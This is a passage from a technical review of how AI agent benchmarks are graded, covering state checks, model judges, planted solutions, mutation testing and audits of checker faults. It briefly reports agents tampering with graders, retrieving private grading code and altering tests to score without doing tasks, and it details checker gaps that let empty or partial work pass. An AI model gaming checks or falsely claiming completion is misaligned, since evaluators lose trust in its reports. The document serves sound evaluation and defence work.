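| Autorubric | None | 131 | 557 | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files and trajectory | 111 | 1,093 | 0.52 |
| Archipelago | Changes between the initial and final state | 60 | 64 | 0.92 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 43 | 78 | 0.92 |
| Sauron | Final state and trajectory | 21 | 44 | 0.96 |

F1 measures how well a grader identifies unmet items, on a scale from 0 to 1. If c is the number of unmet items it catches, a the number of unmet items it passes and b the number of met items it fails, then:

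F1 = 2c / (2c + a + b)

Autorubric, which was given only the request and the reply, made about four times as many wrong fails as wrong passes. An agent that has done a lot of work may say only that it has finished, which leaves the judge little evidence to confirm each item. Hiding the state from the judge can therefore penalise honest agents as well as reward false claims.

The graders that inspected the state did much better, but access to the state did not guarantee accurate grading. Agent-as-a-Judge could inspect both the files and the trajectory, yet it had the lowest F1. It follows a fixed search procedure designed for code-generation tasks.

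Sauron, the grader that Sanayei and colleagues built, looks up evidence in small pieces. One model proposes a claim and names its source. The software then retrieves that source and uses code to check exact values, while a separate model call assesses claims that need interpretation. A verdict stands only if verified claims support it.

In one example, a user asks an agent to update a report on a house-buying fund, and the agent replies that it is done. The saved report lists the month's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data that the agent retrieved during the run shows $1,832.48. Sauron finds the error by comparing the two. A hand-written state check could also have caught it, but only if its author had known the right total in advance.

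For 411 of the items, the evidence was in the agent's process, such as which tool it used or the order in which it acted. Gandalf scored an F1 of 0.90 on these without seeing the trajectory. A judge can detect some steps from the state and guess others from the agent's reply, but those guesses are reliable only if the agent describes its work honestly.

Sanayei and colleagues tested this dependence with 637 pairs of runs, in which one run was unaltered and the other contained a planted fault. They scored each grader by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. Gandalf scored 0.09 without the full trajectory and 0.67 with it, while Sauron scored 0.95. In one type of pair, the researchers changed a stored value so that it contradicted the agent's report. Gandalf scored −0.27 on these pairs even with the trajectory, meaning it flagged the unaltered runs more often than the faulty ones,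 while Sauron scored 0.90. The team that built Sauron also designed the faults, and it warns that the results may not hold for agents trained to exploit the grader.

Most of Sauron's advantage seems to come from having access to both kinds of evidence. In a test on 860 verdicts, hiding the trajectory lowered its F1 from 0.96 to 0.81. Turning off claim verification lowered it only to 0.93 and cut the cost by 40%. The test set contained many planted faults that only the trajectory could reveal, so hiding it would probably lower F1 less on ordinary runs.

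Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 items. In 48 of these, Sauron applied the item more strictly than the annotator did. For example, one item required the next billing date to appear as 22 May 2026, and Sauron rejected a report that omitted the year. Only three of the 65 disagreements were about what the evidence showed, so clearer wording might settle many more of them than extra evidence would.

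### Choosing what the judge sees

In *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 personal-assistant tasks, the model judge sees the conversation and only those tool records that experts selected when building the task. This keeps the input short, but the judge may not see a useful record if the agent approaches the task in a way the experts didn't expect. For items that need exact checking, scripts read the full history of tool calls.

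The paper prints one of these scripts, for a task in which the agent orders two units of a product. The script finds the order number in the reply to the purchase, looks for a later call in which the agent displays that order, and takes the product and quantity from the reply to that later call. An agent that places the right order but never displays it loses two of the four points. An agent that displays the order and then cancels it keeps all four, because the script stops reading once it finds the product. A query to the shop's database at the end of the run would avoid both errors.

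Three human experts reviewed 120 *π-Bench* trajectories and disagreed with 2.66% of the checklist verdicts. When GPT-5.4, the original judge, graded the items again, 2.28% of its verdicts changed. These rates are low for single items, but they add up under all-or-nothing scoring. If each of ten items has an independent 2.28% chance of changing, at least one will change in about 21% of runs.

### A state inferred by a model

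State checks need an environment that stores a state, and building one can take a lot of work. AppWorld, for example, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at PayPal that takes less work. Language models simulate the tools, and another model reads the conversation and tool calls to infer what the database would now contain, which the paper calls a proxy state. A model judge then compares the proxy state and the agent's messages with the outcome that the task's author specified.

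This method can catch an agent that claims to have added $100 to a balance without calling a tool, because the trajectory contains no such tool call. But it has no independent record to check the tools against. The state-tracking model records a change whenever the simulated tool reports success, so a false report becomes part of the proxy state. In a real database, the unchanged balance would show the error.

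Three annotators checked 50 of the inferred updates and judged 92% correct. Chuang and colleagues also report that their judges agree with people more than 90% of the time. But in a sample of 50 conversations, two experts and the judge all agreed on the main question, whether the agent completed the goal, in only 82.7% of cases. They agreed in 94.7% of cases on each of two other labels, which cover information invented by the simulated tools and customer. The three figures average 90.7%.

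Three-way agreement is a strict measure of the judge, because disagreements between the two experts also lower it. If all three gave the same yes-or-no label 82.7% of the time, the judge's agreement with each expert, averaged over the two, was between 82.7% and 91.4%. It was 91.4% only if the experts disagreed with each other in every remaining case.

The five tested agents scored 5 to 12 points lower when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of an OpenAI model, though their ranking stayed the same. A proxy state may therefore be good enough to compare versions of an agent during development, but the absolute success rate depends on the judge.

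### When the state decides

Graders that use both the state and the trajectory need a rule for when the two conflict. Under the instructions for Sauron, the state is "the source of truth", and the trajectory provides leads and evidence about the process. Zhang and colleagues give a similar rule to the models that write their checkers. If comparing the initial and final states can settle a requirement, the trajectory can't overrule the result. They added the rule after some of these checkers accepted runs in which the dialogue contradicted the database.

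An agent's messages may be false. The log of tool calls is harder to fake if the benchmark's software writes it, although a tool can still return a success message when the action failed.

The rule depends on the environment working properly. If a tool reports success but a fault prevents the change, the state shows that the customer did not get the refund, but not that the agent was at fault. A benchmark may still fail the run because the job isn't done, but a developer looking for the agent's mistakes should record that run separately. In the clinical benchmark whose write tool stores nothing by design, the rule would fail every run that required a change to a patient's record.

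Sometimes the state and the trajectory only appear to conflict. If an agent cancels an order and then restores it, the log correctly shows two changes and the database correctly shows an active order. The task's author has to decide whether the order must be active at the end or the agent must never cancel it. A check of the final state can test only the first requirement.

The business records may contain nothing relevant to consent, access to data or the order of actions, so the grader has to check these in the trajectory. If the evidence is missing there too, Zhang and colleagues tell the checker's author to declare the requirement unchecked, whereas Sauron marks the item as unmet and adds a note that evidence is missing. Leaving the item out of the score can hide a real violation, while counting it as unmet can penalise an agent for a gap in the logs. If a customer gave consent by phone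 and the benchmark recorded only the chat, Sauron's policy would fail the agent on that item, but the note would at least alert a reviewer to look for the call.

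## Testing checkers with solutions known to be right or wrong

Testers can check a grader by running it on solutions they already know to be right or wrong. If they instead compare two graders, someone still has to find out which one is right whenever the two disagree about a run.

### Four kinds of planted solution

To audit the checkers released with several benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues turned each list of reference actions into a set of solutions known to be right or wrong. A checker must pass the reference solution and fail a run that does nothing. It must also fail near-misses, which leave out one step of the reference solution or change one value slightly. It must pass harmless variants, which differ from the reference solution only in something irrelevant, such as an extra lookup.

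The furniture-shop delivery shows what such a set can find. Its checker tests the new date, the $12 refund and the message to the customer, and applies the closed-world rule:

| Planted solution | Right verdict | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass |
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Leaves out the refund | Fail | Fail |
| Refunds $13 | Fail | Fail |
| Looks up the order twice | Pass | Pass |
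| Writes "11 December" instead of "Friday" | Pass | Fail |
| Confirms the new date but doesn't mention the refund | Fail | Pass |

The checker gets the last two rows wrong because its message item tests only for the word "Friday".

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why a test set needs both wrong solutions and harmless variants. They imagine three useless checkers. Wrong solutions expose the one that accepts everything, correct solutions expose the one that rejects everything, and only harmless variants expose the one that accepts just the reference solution. Their test set has 4,993 planted solutions for 222 tasks, including 1,344 harmless variants and 798 attacks, which try to exploit gaps in the checker.

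Testers can also use a correct solution to one task as a wrong solution to a similar task. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) gave each checker correct runs of tasks that differed from its own in a single detail, such as an amount or a recipient. The checkers rejected all 118 runs.

A planted error can be harmless, so testers have to examine unexpected passes before blaming the checker. Abrich left out part of the work in 93 WorkArena runs, and the checkers passed nine of them. In all nine, the form already contained the requested value by default, so the saved record was correct. Zhang and colleagues cut short or corrupted 133 Terminal-Bench solutions. The benchmark's tests accepted 44, but 34 of those still met every requirement, so only ten were wrong passes.

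### Deleting a check

A test set can contain many solutions and still leave part of a checker untested. Mutation testing can reveal these gaps. In software engineering, it means putting a small fault into a program to see whether the program's tests detect it. To apply it to a checker, testers delete one check and grade the planted solutions again. If no verdict changes, the test set could not have shown whether that check worked.

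Suppose a checker V passes a solution only if all its checks hold, and V₋ᵢ is the same checker without check i. The test set exposes the deletion if it contains a solution c for which:

V(c) = fail and V₋ᵢ(c) = pass

Detecting that a check is missing requires a solution that would fail only that check. In the furniture shop, the run that leaves out only the refund reveals that the refund check is missing. The do-nothing run does not, because it still fails the checks on the delivery and the message. Solutions with a single error are therefore more useful here than solutions that go badly wrong.

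When two checks overlap, deleting one may not change the checker's result. For example, if a checker tests both the final database and the agent's calls, a solution that omits a refund still fails after either check is deleted. To test one of two overlapping checks, Yin and colleagues disable the other in both the original and modified checkers. They made 1,410 modifications to the checkers for their 222 tasks and detected every one with their planted solutions.

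Mutation testing cannot reveal a check that the author forgot to write, because there is nothing to delete. If the furniture checklist had no refund item, the only way to expose the gap would be to test a near-miss solution that leaves out the refund and see that it wrongly passes.

On the benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues applied all their requirements, they trusted a task's test set only if it met five conditions. The set had to expose such deletions and include both solutions the checker accepted and solutions it rejected. The checker had to accept the reference solution, people had to settle every unexpected verdict by hand, and three repeated runs had to agree.

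### Passing without doing anything

The simplest planted solution is a run that does nothing. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that an agent that only returned empty responses would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. These tasks involve requests the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so an unchanged database passes. The airline figure is higher than GPT-4o's original score of 35%.

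The 38% is the most an agent could gain from this flaw. Real agents probably gained less, because an agent that looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses deserves to pass.

τ-bench's search for required information had a smaller gap. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the required information is text copied from the database. An agent that recited the entire database would pass them.

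Zhu and colleagues found a different fault in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. One type of attack makes the database pause and measures the delay. The checker searched the database's log for the pause command, but the command can appear there without ever running. Agents could therefore pass without causing a delay, which inflated their scores by 32.5 percentage points. In another part of the benchmark, agents passed trial runs so consistently that the team suspected a bug. They found a shortcut to the target server, and closing it lowered success rates by 10%.

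Zhu and colleagues give three rules for checkers that compare states:

- The reference should cover every state that a successful run can produce.
- The comparison should include parts of the state that the task does not concern, so that it can detect stray changes.
- The correct state should be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to produce it.

The first rule guards against wrong fails and the other two against wrong passes. An impossible request breaks the third rule completely.

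### Near-misses in τ²-bench

Zhang and colleagues repeated the do-nothing test on τ²-bench in 2026 and added near-misses. They ran planted solutions for 146 airline and banking tasks through the official checker:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Every planted solution gets the right verdict | 89 |
| The do-nothing run fails, but at least one near-miss passes | 33 |
| The do-nothing run passes the database comparison | 24 |

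All 24 tasks are in the airline domain. One also requires the agent's messages to include certain information, which a do-nothing run doesn't provide. Doing nothing earns full marks on the other 23, which are nearly half of the airline tasks.

The problem therefore remained after a substantial revision. The release that introduced the banking tasks, called τ³-bench, also made more than 75 task fixes, according to Barres and colleagues. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, describes many of its fixes as driven by the community. The fixes removed wrong reference actions, clarified instructions and corrected impossible constraints. None of these changes stops an unchanged database from passing when the agent should refuse.

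On the 33 tasks where a near-miss passed, the checker caught 53% of a task's near-misses on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent that skips one required step or gets one value slightly wrong would pass about half the time. This applies only to the 33 tasks. On the 89 tasks with no wrong verdicts, the checker caught every near-miss, so the average across both groups is:

(89 × 100% + 33 × 53%) / 122 ≈ 87%

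Neither figure is the wrong-pass rate for real agents, because agents also fail in bigger ways, such as giving up after a tool error. Suppose a fifth of an agent's failed runs on the 33 tasks contain one small error of the planted kind, and the checker catches all the other failed runs. The wrong-pass rate is then 0.2 × 0.47, or about 9%. It would reach 47% only if every failed run contained such an error.

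In a different kind of test, reported by Abrich, Sun edited correct final states from τ²-bench, AppWorld and another benchmark, ToolSandbox, and ran the official checkers on them. The checkers rejected 100 of the 110 harmful edits, and all ten misses were in ToolSandbox. The harmful edits all changed the stored state, but leaving out a step such as a lookup may not, which could explain why some near-misses pass.

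The τ²-bench checker accepted all the harmless variants. But the variants stayed close to the reference solution, so this result is only weak evidence of how the checker would grade an agent that took a very different route.

### Checks that miss the point of the task

Leading agents solve less than 1% of the hardest tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate checking program for each task. Zhang and colleagues used two language models to audit 82 of these programs, which total about 43,000 lines of code. One model read the code and reported 723 suspected faults. The other tried to refute each report and did not refute 158 of them.

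The team then tested 70 of the surviving reports by running a solution that should get a wrong verdict if the fault was real. The tests confirmed 36 faults and refuted two, and one test failed to run. The other 31 tests were inconclusive because even the reference solution did not get full marks in the team's set-up. The confirmed faults affected 27 of the 82 tasks.

The true number is probably higher, because nearly all the tests with a clear result confirmed the fault. Counting the surviving reports that the team could not confirm by running a solution would raise the total to 62 tasks. That could be too high, since the faults that are easiest to demonstrate may also be the ones most likely to be real.

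In one of the faulty tasks, the agent has to process a set of transactions and assign each to a customer. The checker compares five overall counts with the expected values but does not check which customer each transaction was assigned to. A solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks, even though a company could not use it to work out whom to bill. A near-miss solution that assigned a single transaction to the wrong customer would have exposed the gap.

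In another task, the agent must do a statistical analysis of survival times. The checker searches the agent's script for five patterns, and a single line that never runs can satisfy all of them. The checker passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. Like CVE-Bench's log search, it looks for words that usually accompany the right action and doesn't test the result.

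The audit also found checkers that were too strict. One gave zero to standard commands for a widely used job-scheduling program. Of the 158 suspected faults, 91 would make the checker too lenient and 29 too strict.

### Changes nobody asked for

Most of these near-misses leave out part of the work or do it wrongly. Abrich also created runs that did everything requested and then made one unrequested change. He tested 48 AppWorld tasks and 39 WorkArena tasks, and read the stored data himself to determine what each run had done.

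The checkers were good at catching missing and incorrect work. AppWorld's checkers rejected all 168 runs with these faults, and WorkArena's rejected all but nine, in which the omission was harmless. Runs with extra changes were more likely to pass.

In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send Venmo payment requests to three colleagues who haven't paid their share of a dinner. Abrich's edited run sent one of the requests twice and still passed, because the checker matches each new request to the share its recipient owes but doesn't count the requests. In a task that adds songs to a queue, the edited run added one song twice and also passed.

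Abrich tested 16 task templates. In 11 of them, repeating the last action left every count of stored changes the same. Of the other five, the checkers caught the repeat in three and missed it in two. Those two templates have three variants each, which makes six wrong passes in all.

The WorkArena fault is less obvious because the benchmark already has a check for extra changes. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent edits a field that the task does not mention. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the checker can read it. When Abrich ran the checker once after submission, it passed all 36 usable runs in which he had filled in an extra field.

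WorkArena's software can also run the checker after every step. When run after each field, the checker caught the extra change whenever Abrich filled in the extra field first or a drop-down menu last. It missed the change in all eight runs where he filled in a text field or a link to another record last. According to Abrich, the page registers a change to these fields only when the cursor leaves them, so if the agent's next click submits the form, the page sets the flag and immediately loses it.

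These results show weaknesses in the checkers but not how often they matter in practice. Abrich chose his edits after reading the checkers' code, and the 36 WorkArena runs cover only 12 fields on two forms. Variants of a task nearly always got the same verdict, so three variants provide little more evidence than one.

Agents sometimes made duplicate payment requests in old AppWorld runs. Of 249 published runs that created a payment request, 29 made the same call twice. All 29 failed the benchmark's tests, nine of them on a test that required exactly one new request. None of the 89 successful runs contained a repeat, so no run passed wrongly because of this mistake. However, these runs were not from the tasks with faulty checkers, so they don't show how often those checkers would wrongly pass an agent.

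The gap could also affect training. Abrich identifies three training methods that calculate rewards from AppWorld's tests and use a set of tasks that includes the dinner task. All three would reward the run with the duplicate request as much as a correct run, so training would not discourage the mistake.

### Faults in the surrounding software

Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and excluded 45 because of faults in the materials that came with them:

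| Fault | Tasks excluded |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench's software counted skipped tests as passes | 35 |
| The answer key conflicted with the rules on leaving out optional values | 5 |
| Software for a coding benchmark misread test reports and gave full credit for empty ones | 3 |
| A checker treated a browser that failed to start as proof that a web page was safe | 1 |
| A checker gave different verdicts on the same solution | 1 |

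One fault in shared code accounts for 35 of the 45 tasks, so the total overstates how many separate mistakes the developers made. Even if the tests for those tasks are well written, the software that reads their results can count a test that never ran as a pass.

When tests are skipped, a report is empty or a browser doesn't start, the software treats missing evidence as success. A state check can do the same. For example, the condition "every new refund is for $12" is true when there are no new refunds, so the check's author also needs to test that a refund exists. Running the check on an agent that does nothing will show whether that test is missing.

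Eighty of the tasks, including 32 from τ²-bench, are graded by the environment's state or the agent's interaction with it. None of the 45 exclusions came from these tasks. This looks better than the other audit's result of 57 weak tasks out of 146, but the two teams used different tasks and planted different errors.

The tools in a simulated environment can also have faults that a checker may be unable to detect. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* compares tools with their own descriptions. AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden malicious instructions can mislead agents, has a tool for reserving a rental car. The tool's success message includes the end of the rental period, but the tool never stores it. A check of the stored record therefore can't distinguish an agent that books the car for a month from one that correctly books it for a weekend. At least five of AgentDojo's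 25 tools that change the state did not match their descriptions.

In τ²-bench's telecom domain, a tool that adds mobile data should refuse if the customer's line is suspended, but the code for that rule is switched off. The auditors constructed 1,120 runs in which an agent added data to a suspended line, and the checker passed all of them. When they repaired the tool so that it refused, the checker marked the runs as failed. No reference solution uses the tool on a suspended line, so running the reference solutions would not have revealed the fault. The constructed runs show how the checker handles this situation, but not how many tasks include it.

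### Acting on the grader

The planted solutions described so far use only actions the task allows, but an agent may also be able to interfere with the software that grades it. In April 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that an agent built by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got near-perfect scores on most of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. In July, five agents retrieved private grading code in an OpenAI evaluation, according to a company account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026).

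Testing a checker with ordinary near-misses would not reveal this problem, because even a correct checker can give a false score if an agent can change it or the evidence it reads. But protecting AppWorld's checker from the agent would not catch the duplicate payment request, which the agent makes through the normal tools.

### Repairing the checkers

Developers can prevent interference by isolating the grader. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping the correct answers out of the agent's reach. They found that agents could alter the tests in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. The tests, the reference state and the checker should all be outside the agent's environment, and the checker should run after the agent has lost access.

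The evidence also needs protection. WorkArena's flag disappeared during normal use. When Abrich changed the software to store the flag outside the web page, the checker rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones.

To catch side effects, a checker must also test what should stay the same. For the dinner task, Abrich added an assertion that each colleague who still owes money gets exactly one new payment request. For the song task, he required the queue to grow by exactly the number of songs requested. The repaired checkers rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs.

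A stricter checker may fail runs that it should pass, so Abrich also tested the repaired checkers on 13 earlier agent runs that the original checkers had accepted. The repaired checkers accepted all 13, but in one run the agent had also started playing music without being asked. Counting the songs in the queue could not detect that, but a closed-world rule like Agent-Diff's would if the recorded state included the music player's status.

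Before releasing a benchmark, developers should also run a do-nothing agent on every task. This needs no calls to a language model, and it would have exposed the gaps in τ-bench's airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the results of such trivial agents alongside those of real agents. If a do-nothing agent scores 38%, readers can see that an agent that scores 45% may have achieved very little.

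Developers should keep the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes, because refusing forbidden requests is an important part of customer service, but they could pair each one with a nearly identical task in which the request is allowed. For example, one airline customer might ask to change a basic economy ticket and another to change a ticket whose rules permit it. If agents get credit only for handling both requests correctly, an agent that always refuses or always agrees scores zero on the pair.

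## Re-examining published results

Planted solutions show which errors a checker can make, but not how often those errors occur in agents' runs. To find out, auditors can compare what each agent did in published runs with the verdict it received. This saves the expense of running agents, but it depends on the records the original researchers kept.

### 150 runs recorded as failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, all with a score of zero. The auditors took 93 runs from AgentRewardBench, a public collection of runs on web benchmarks, and 57 from three agents' published runs on OSWorld-Verified. They spread the sample across agents.

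Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, separately read each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They labeled each run a genuine failure, a wrong fail, a broken task or unclear. A broken task is one that no agent could have completed, for example because a website was down. For genuine failures, the models also named a cause.

Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they agreed. The auditors used the two groups' label where they agreed and a majority vote where they didn't. For the 46 runs that people didn't label, the auditors kept the label the models had agreed on.

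| Benchmark | What its checker examines | Runs | Wrong fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Files, settings and programs on the virtual machine | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | The answer, the page address and the page's contents | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
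| AssistantBench | The answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 |

The 95% interval is 6.7% to 16.6% for wrong fails and 2.3% to 9.3% for broken tasks. In one wrong fail on WebArena, the agent correctly listed the five posts in a books forum that recommended a single book, but the checker's text matching rejected the list. One of the broken OSWorld tasks requires the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery.

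The intervals account for chance in which runs were chosen, but not for disagreement over the labels. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, the share labelled as either a wrong fail or a broken task ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Those 104 include every run the models disagreed on, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary runs. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified only 8 wrong fails instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet 6 instead of 10.

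### Why WorkArena's checks did better than OSWorld's

The auditors attribute OSWorld's eight wrong fails to valid solutions that its checks did not allow for. Such solutions are less likely in WorkArena. Its form-filling tasks give the agent the values to enter, so nearly every correct run produces the same record. On a desktop, an agent can often complete a task in several ways that leave different files or settings.

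The agents' success rates may also have contributed. A checker can wrongly fail only runs that succeeded, so a benchmark that agents rarely solve will have few wrong fails among its recorded failures, however strict its checks are. With p as the true success rate, f as the wrong-fail rate and g as the wrong-pass rate, the share of recorded failures that are wrong is:

m = pf / (pf + (1 − p)(1 − g))

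Suppose a checker wrongly fails 10% of successful runs and never passes a bad one. If agents succeed 20% of the time, 2.4% of the recorded failures are really successes, and this share rises to 29% if agents succeed 80% of the time. Some of the WorkArena runs were far from successful. In one, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

Chance could also explain part of the difference. WorkArena had no runs wrongly marked as failures out of 24, but the 95% interval for its error rate extends to 14%, and OSWorld's is 7% to 25%. If both benchmarks had the same underlying rate, there would be about a 5% chance that all eight errors were in OSWorld.

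The WorkArena result also gives no evidence about wrong passes. Abrich found that WorkArena's checks usually passed runs with an extra form field filled in. The benchmark records such runs as successes, so they could not appear in this sample.

### Tasks that stop working

A task that works at release can break later. Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section had broken because websites had changed. Many of the checks find information on a live page by the name or position of an element in the page's code. If a redesign removes that element, the check fails the run whatever the agent did.

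Zhu and colleagues estimate that broken tasks lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in the Chrome section. Thirteen of the section's 46 tasks, or 28%, were broken, so the estimate implies that the agent would have passed all 13 if they had worked.

The five AssistantBench tasks broke for a similar reason, as agents ran into search engines that no longer worked and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to freeze the environment when they release a benchmark. Freezing it would defeat the purpose of AssistantBench, which tests searches of the open web. For such tasks, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends dating each task and its reference answer and logging the sources agents retrieve.

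Freezing the environment does not help if the task was faulty from the start. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined runs by 13 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They looked first at tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and those that stronger agents failed relatively often. Model judges then read the runs, without seeing the scores, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 tasks:

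- In nine, the reference actions conflicted with the airline's policy.
- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grading was wrong.

When Kirgis and colleagues left out these tasks, the average pass^5 (five successes in five runs) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' ability, but the figures don't show that. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks passed, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is 10. The score nearly doubled because the number of tasks halved while the number passed barely changed. Removing any 25 tasks that agents nearly always fail would have the same effect. Finding out how much ability the faults hid would require repairing the tasks and running the agents again.

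Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 on the 25 sound tasks. But reading the runs showed that in the 13 of those tasks where the customer pushes for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and break the airline's policy.

### 28 faults in one test suite

Developers can find many such faults by investigating surprising failures themselves. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes 28 checker faults that the team found while building and auditing ReviveBench, a set of 23 software-engineering tasks in which agents revive old programs or write new ones from a specification. Twenty-four of the faults rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the team had first blamed the model.

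Some faults were thresholds that no correct solution could reach. Running the reference program through the checker hadn't revealed them, because the reference answers and the checker could share assumptions. Liu and colleagues therefore also solved each case by the method given in the instructions. They found four tolerances that this method couldn't meet, and deleted one case.

Other faults appeared when several models failed in the same way. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures, and the checker rejected them all because the reference answer included a scale factor missing from the instructions. Agreement among models isn't proof that the reference is wrong, though. In another case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference. The reference was correct, but the grading code measured area by a different convention.

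Both wrong passes came from weak pass conditions. One rule required success in at least 90% of cases, so a program that got 12 of 13 circuit designs right earned full marks, even though the checker had proved the remaining design wrong. In a fluid-dynamics task, a 134-line program passed without simulating anything. It used formulas from the instructions and reported an error of zero, and the checker accepted that figure instead of calculating the error from the results. A checklist for office work would have the same weakness if it accepted the refund total in the agent's report instead of adding up the refund records.

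### Why the two kinds of audit disagree

These audits mostly find checkers that are too strict, while planted solutions mostly expose wrong passes. The two methods can find opposite errors in the same set of tasks. For example, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, yet Kirgis and colleagues found that half of them have problems that can cause good runs to fail.

Both results can be right, because each method looks for a different error. A wrong pass is recorded as a success, so an auditor who reads only failures never sees one. ReviveBench also found many of its faults by investigating rejected work. Near-misses and do-nothing runs, by contrast, can expose only wrong passes, and harmless variants usually stay too close to the reference solution to include the unexpected routes that cause trouble on OSWorld.

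To see how much this matters, suppose a benchmark records success in 60 of 100 runs. If 10.7% of the 40 recorded failures are wrong, about four of them were really successes, and the true rate is 64%. With the interval from the audit of 150 runs, the hidden share is between 2.7 and 6.6 points. This calculation assumes that all 60 recorded successes are right. In general, if S is the recorded success rate, m the share of recorded failures that are wrong and h the share of recorded successes that are wrong:

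true success rate = S(1 − h) + (1 − S)m

If 7% of the recorded successes are wrong, the two errors cancel and the true success rate is still 60%. If more are wrong, the benchmark overstates the agent's ability. So an audit of failures alone can't show whether the overall score is too low or too high.

The 10.7% figure also shouldn't be applied to other benchmarks or stronger agents. It combines five benchmarks with very different checkers, and as agents improve, a larger share of their recorded failures will be grading errors, even if the checker stays the same.

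Fewer auditors have examined successes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-read 30 AgentRewardBench runs labelled as successes and judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it opened one showing a mobile screenshot. This result shows that recorded successes need checking too, but it doesn't give an error rate for state checks, because people had assigned the original labels.

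*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compares audits that read agents' runs with audits that read only the task materials. On most of the benchmarks audited both ways, the audits that read runs flagged tasks the agent had passed at a rate similar to or higher than tasks it had failed.

An auditor can estimate both errors by choosing runs at random, whatever their verdict. A simple correction is:

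corrected rate = recorded rate + (wrong fails − wrong passes) / runs re-examined

Suppose an auditor re-examines 120 of 1,000 runs and finds five wrong fails and two wrong passes. The net correction is five minus two, or three runs in 120, which raises a recorded pass rate of 60% by 2.5 points to 62.5%. The margin of error is about four points either way, so even a careful audit of 120 runs would not show whether the recorded pass rate was too low.

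*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) tested a more refined version of this correction in simulations of model judges. When people labelled a random 12% of the runs, the average error was about two points. Estimating the judge's error rates on a separate set of runs and applying them to the new ones gave an average error of 19 points with 600 labels and still nearly eight points with 4,800.

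### Runs that never reached the grader

A score can also be wrong because the surrounding software never runs the checker. Liu studied this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares models and scaffolds on several benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes software meant to eliminate common implementation bugs. The developers tested the software on 21,730 runs.

HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, and Generalist is meant for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks whose reference actions look up or change data, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and it scored lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose scaffold lowers accuracy.

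The real cause of Generalist's lower score was that it often stopped without the formal ending that starts τ-bench's grader. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's, and the software recorded the rest as failures. Liu replayed the actions from the ungraded runs and applied τ-bench's own scoring rule. Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, and the gap between them disappeared. As a check, Liu re-ran the grader on all 1,951 records it had already graded and got the recorded score every time.

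Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks that only require the agent to look things up. A run passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, so it can get credit without looking anything up. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's score rose less, from 28% to 33%. This smaller gain is stronger evidence of ability, because the agent made the required change itself in all 23 newly passed runs.

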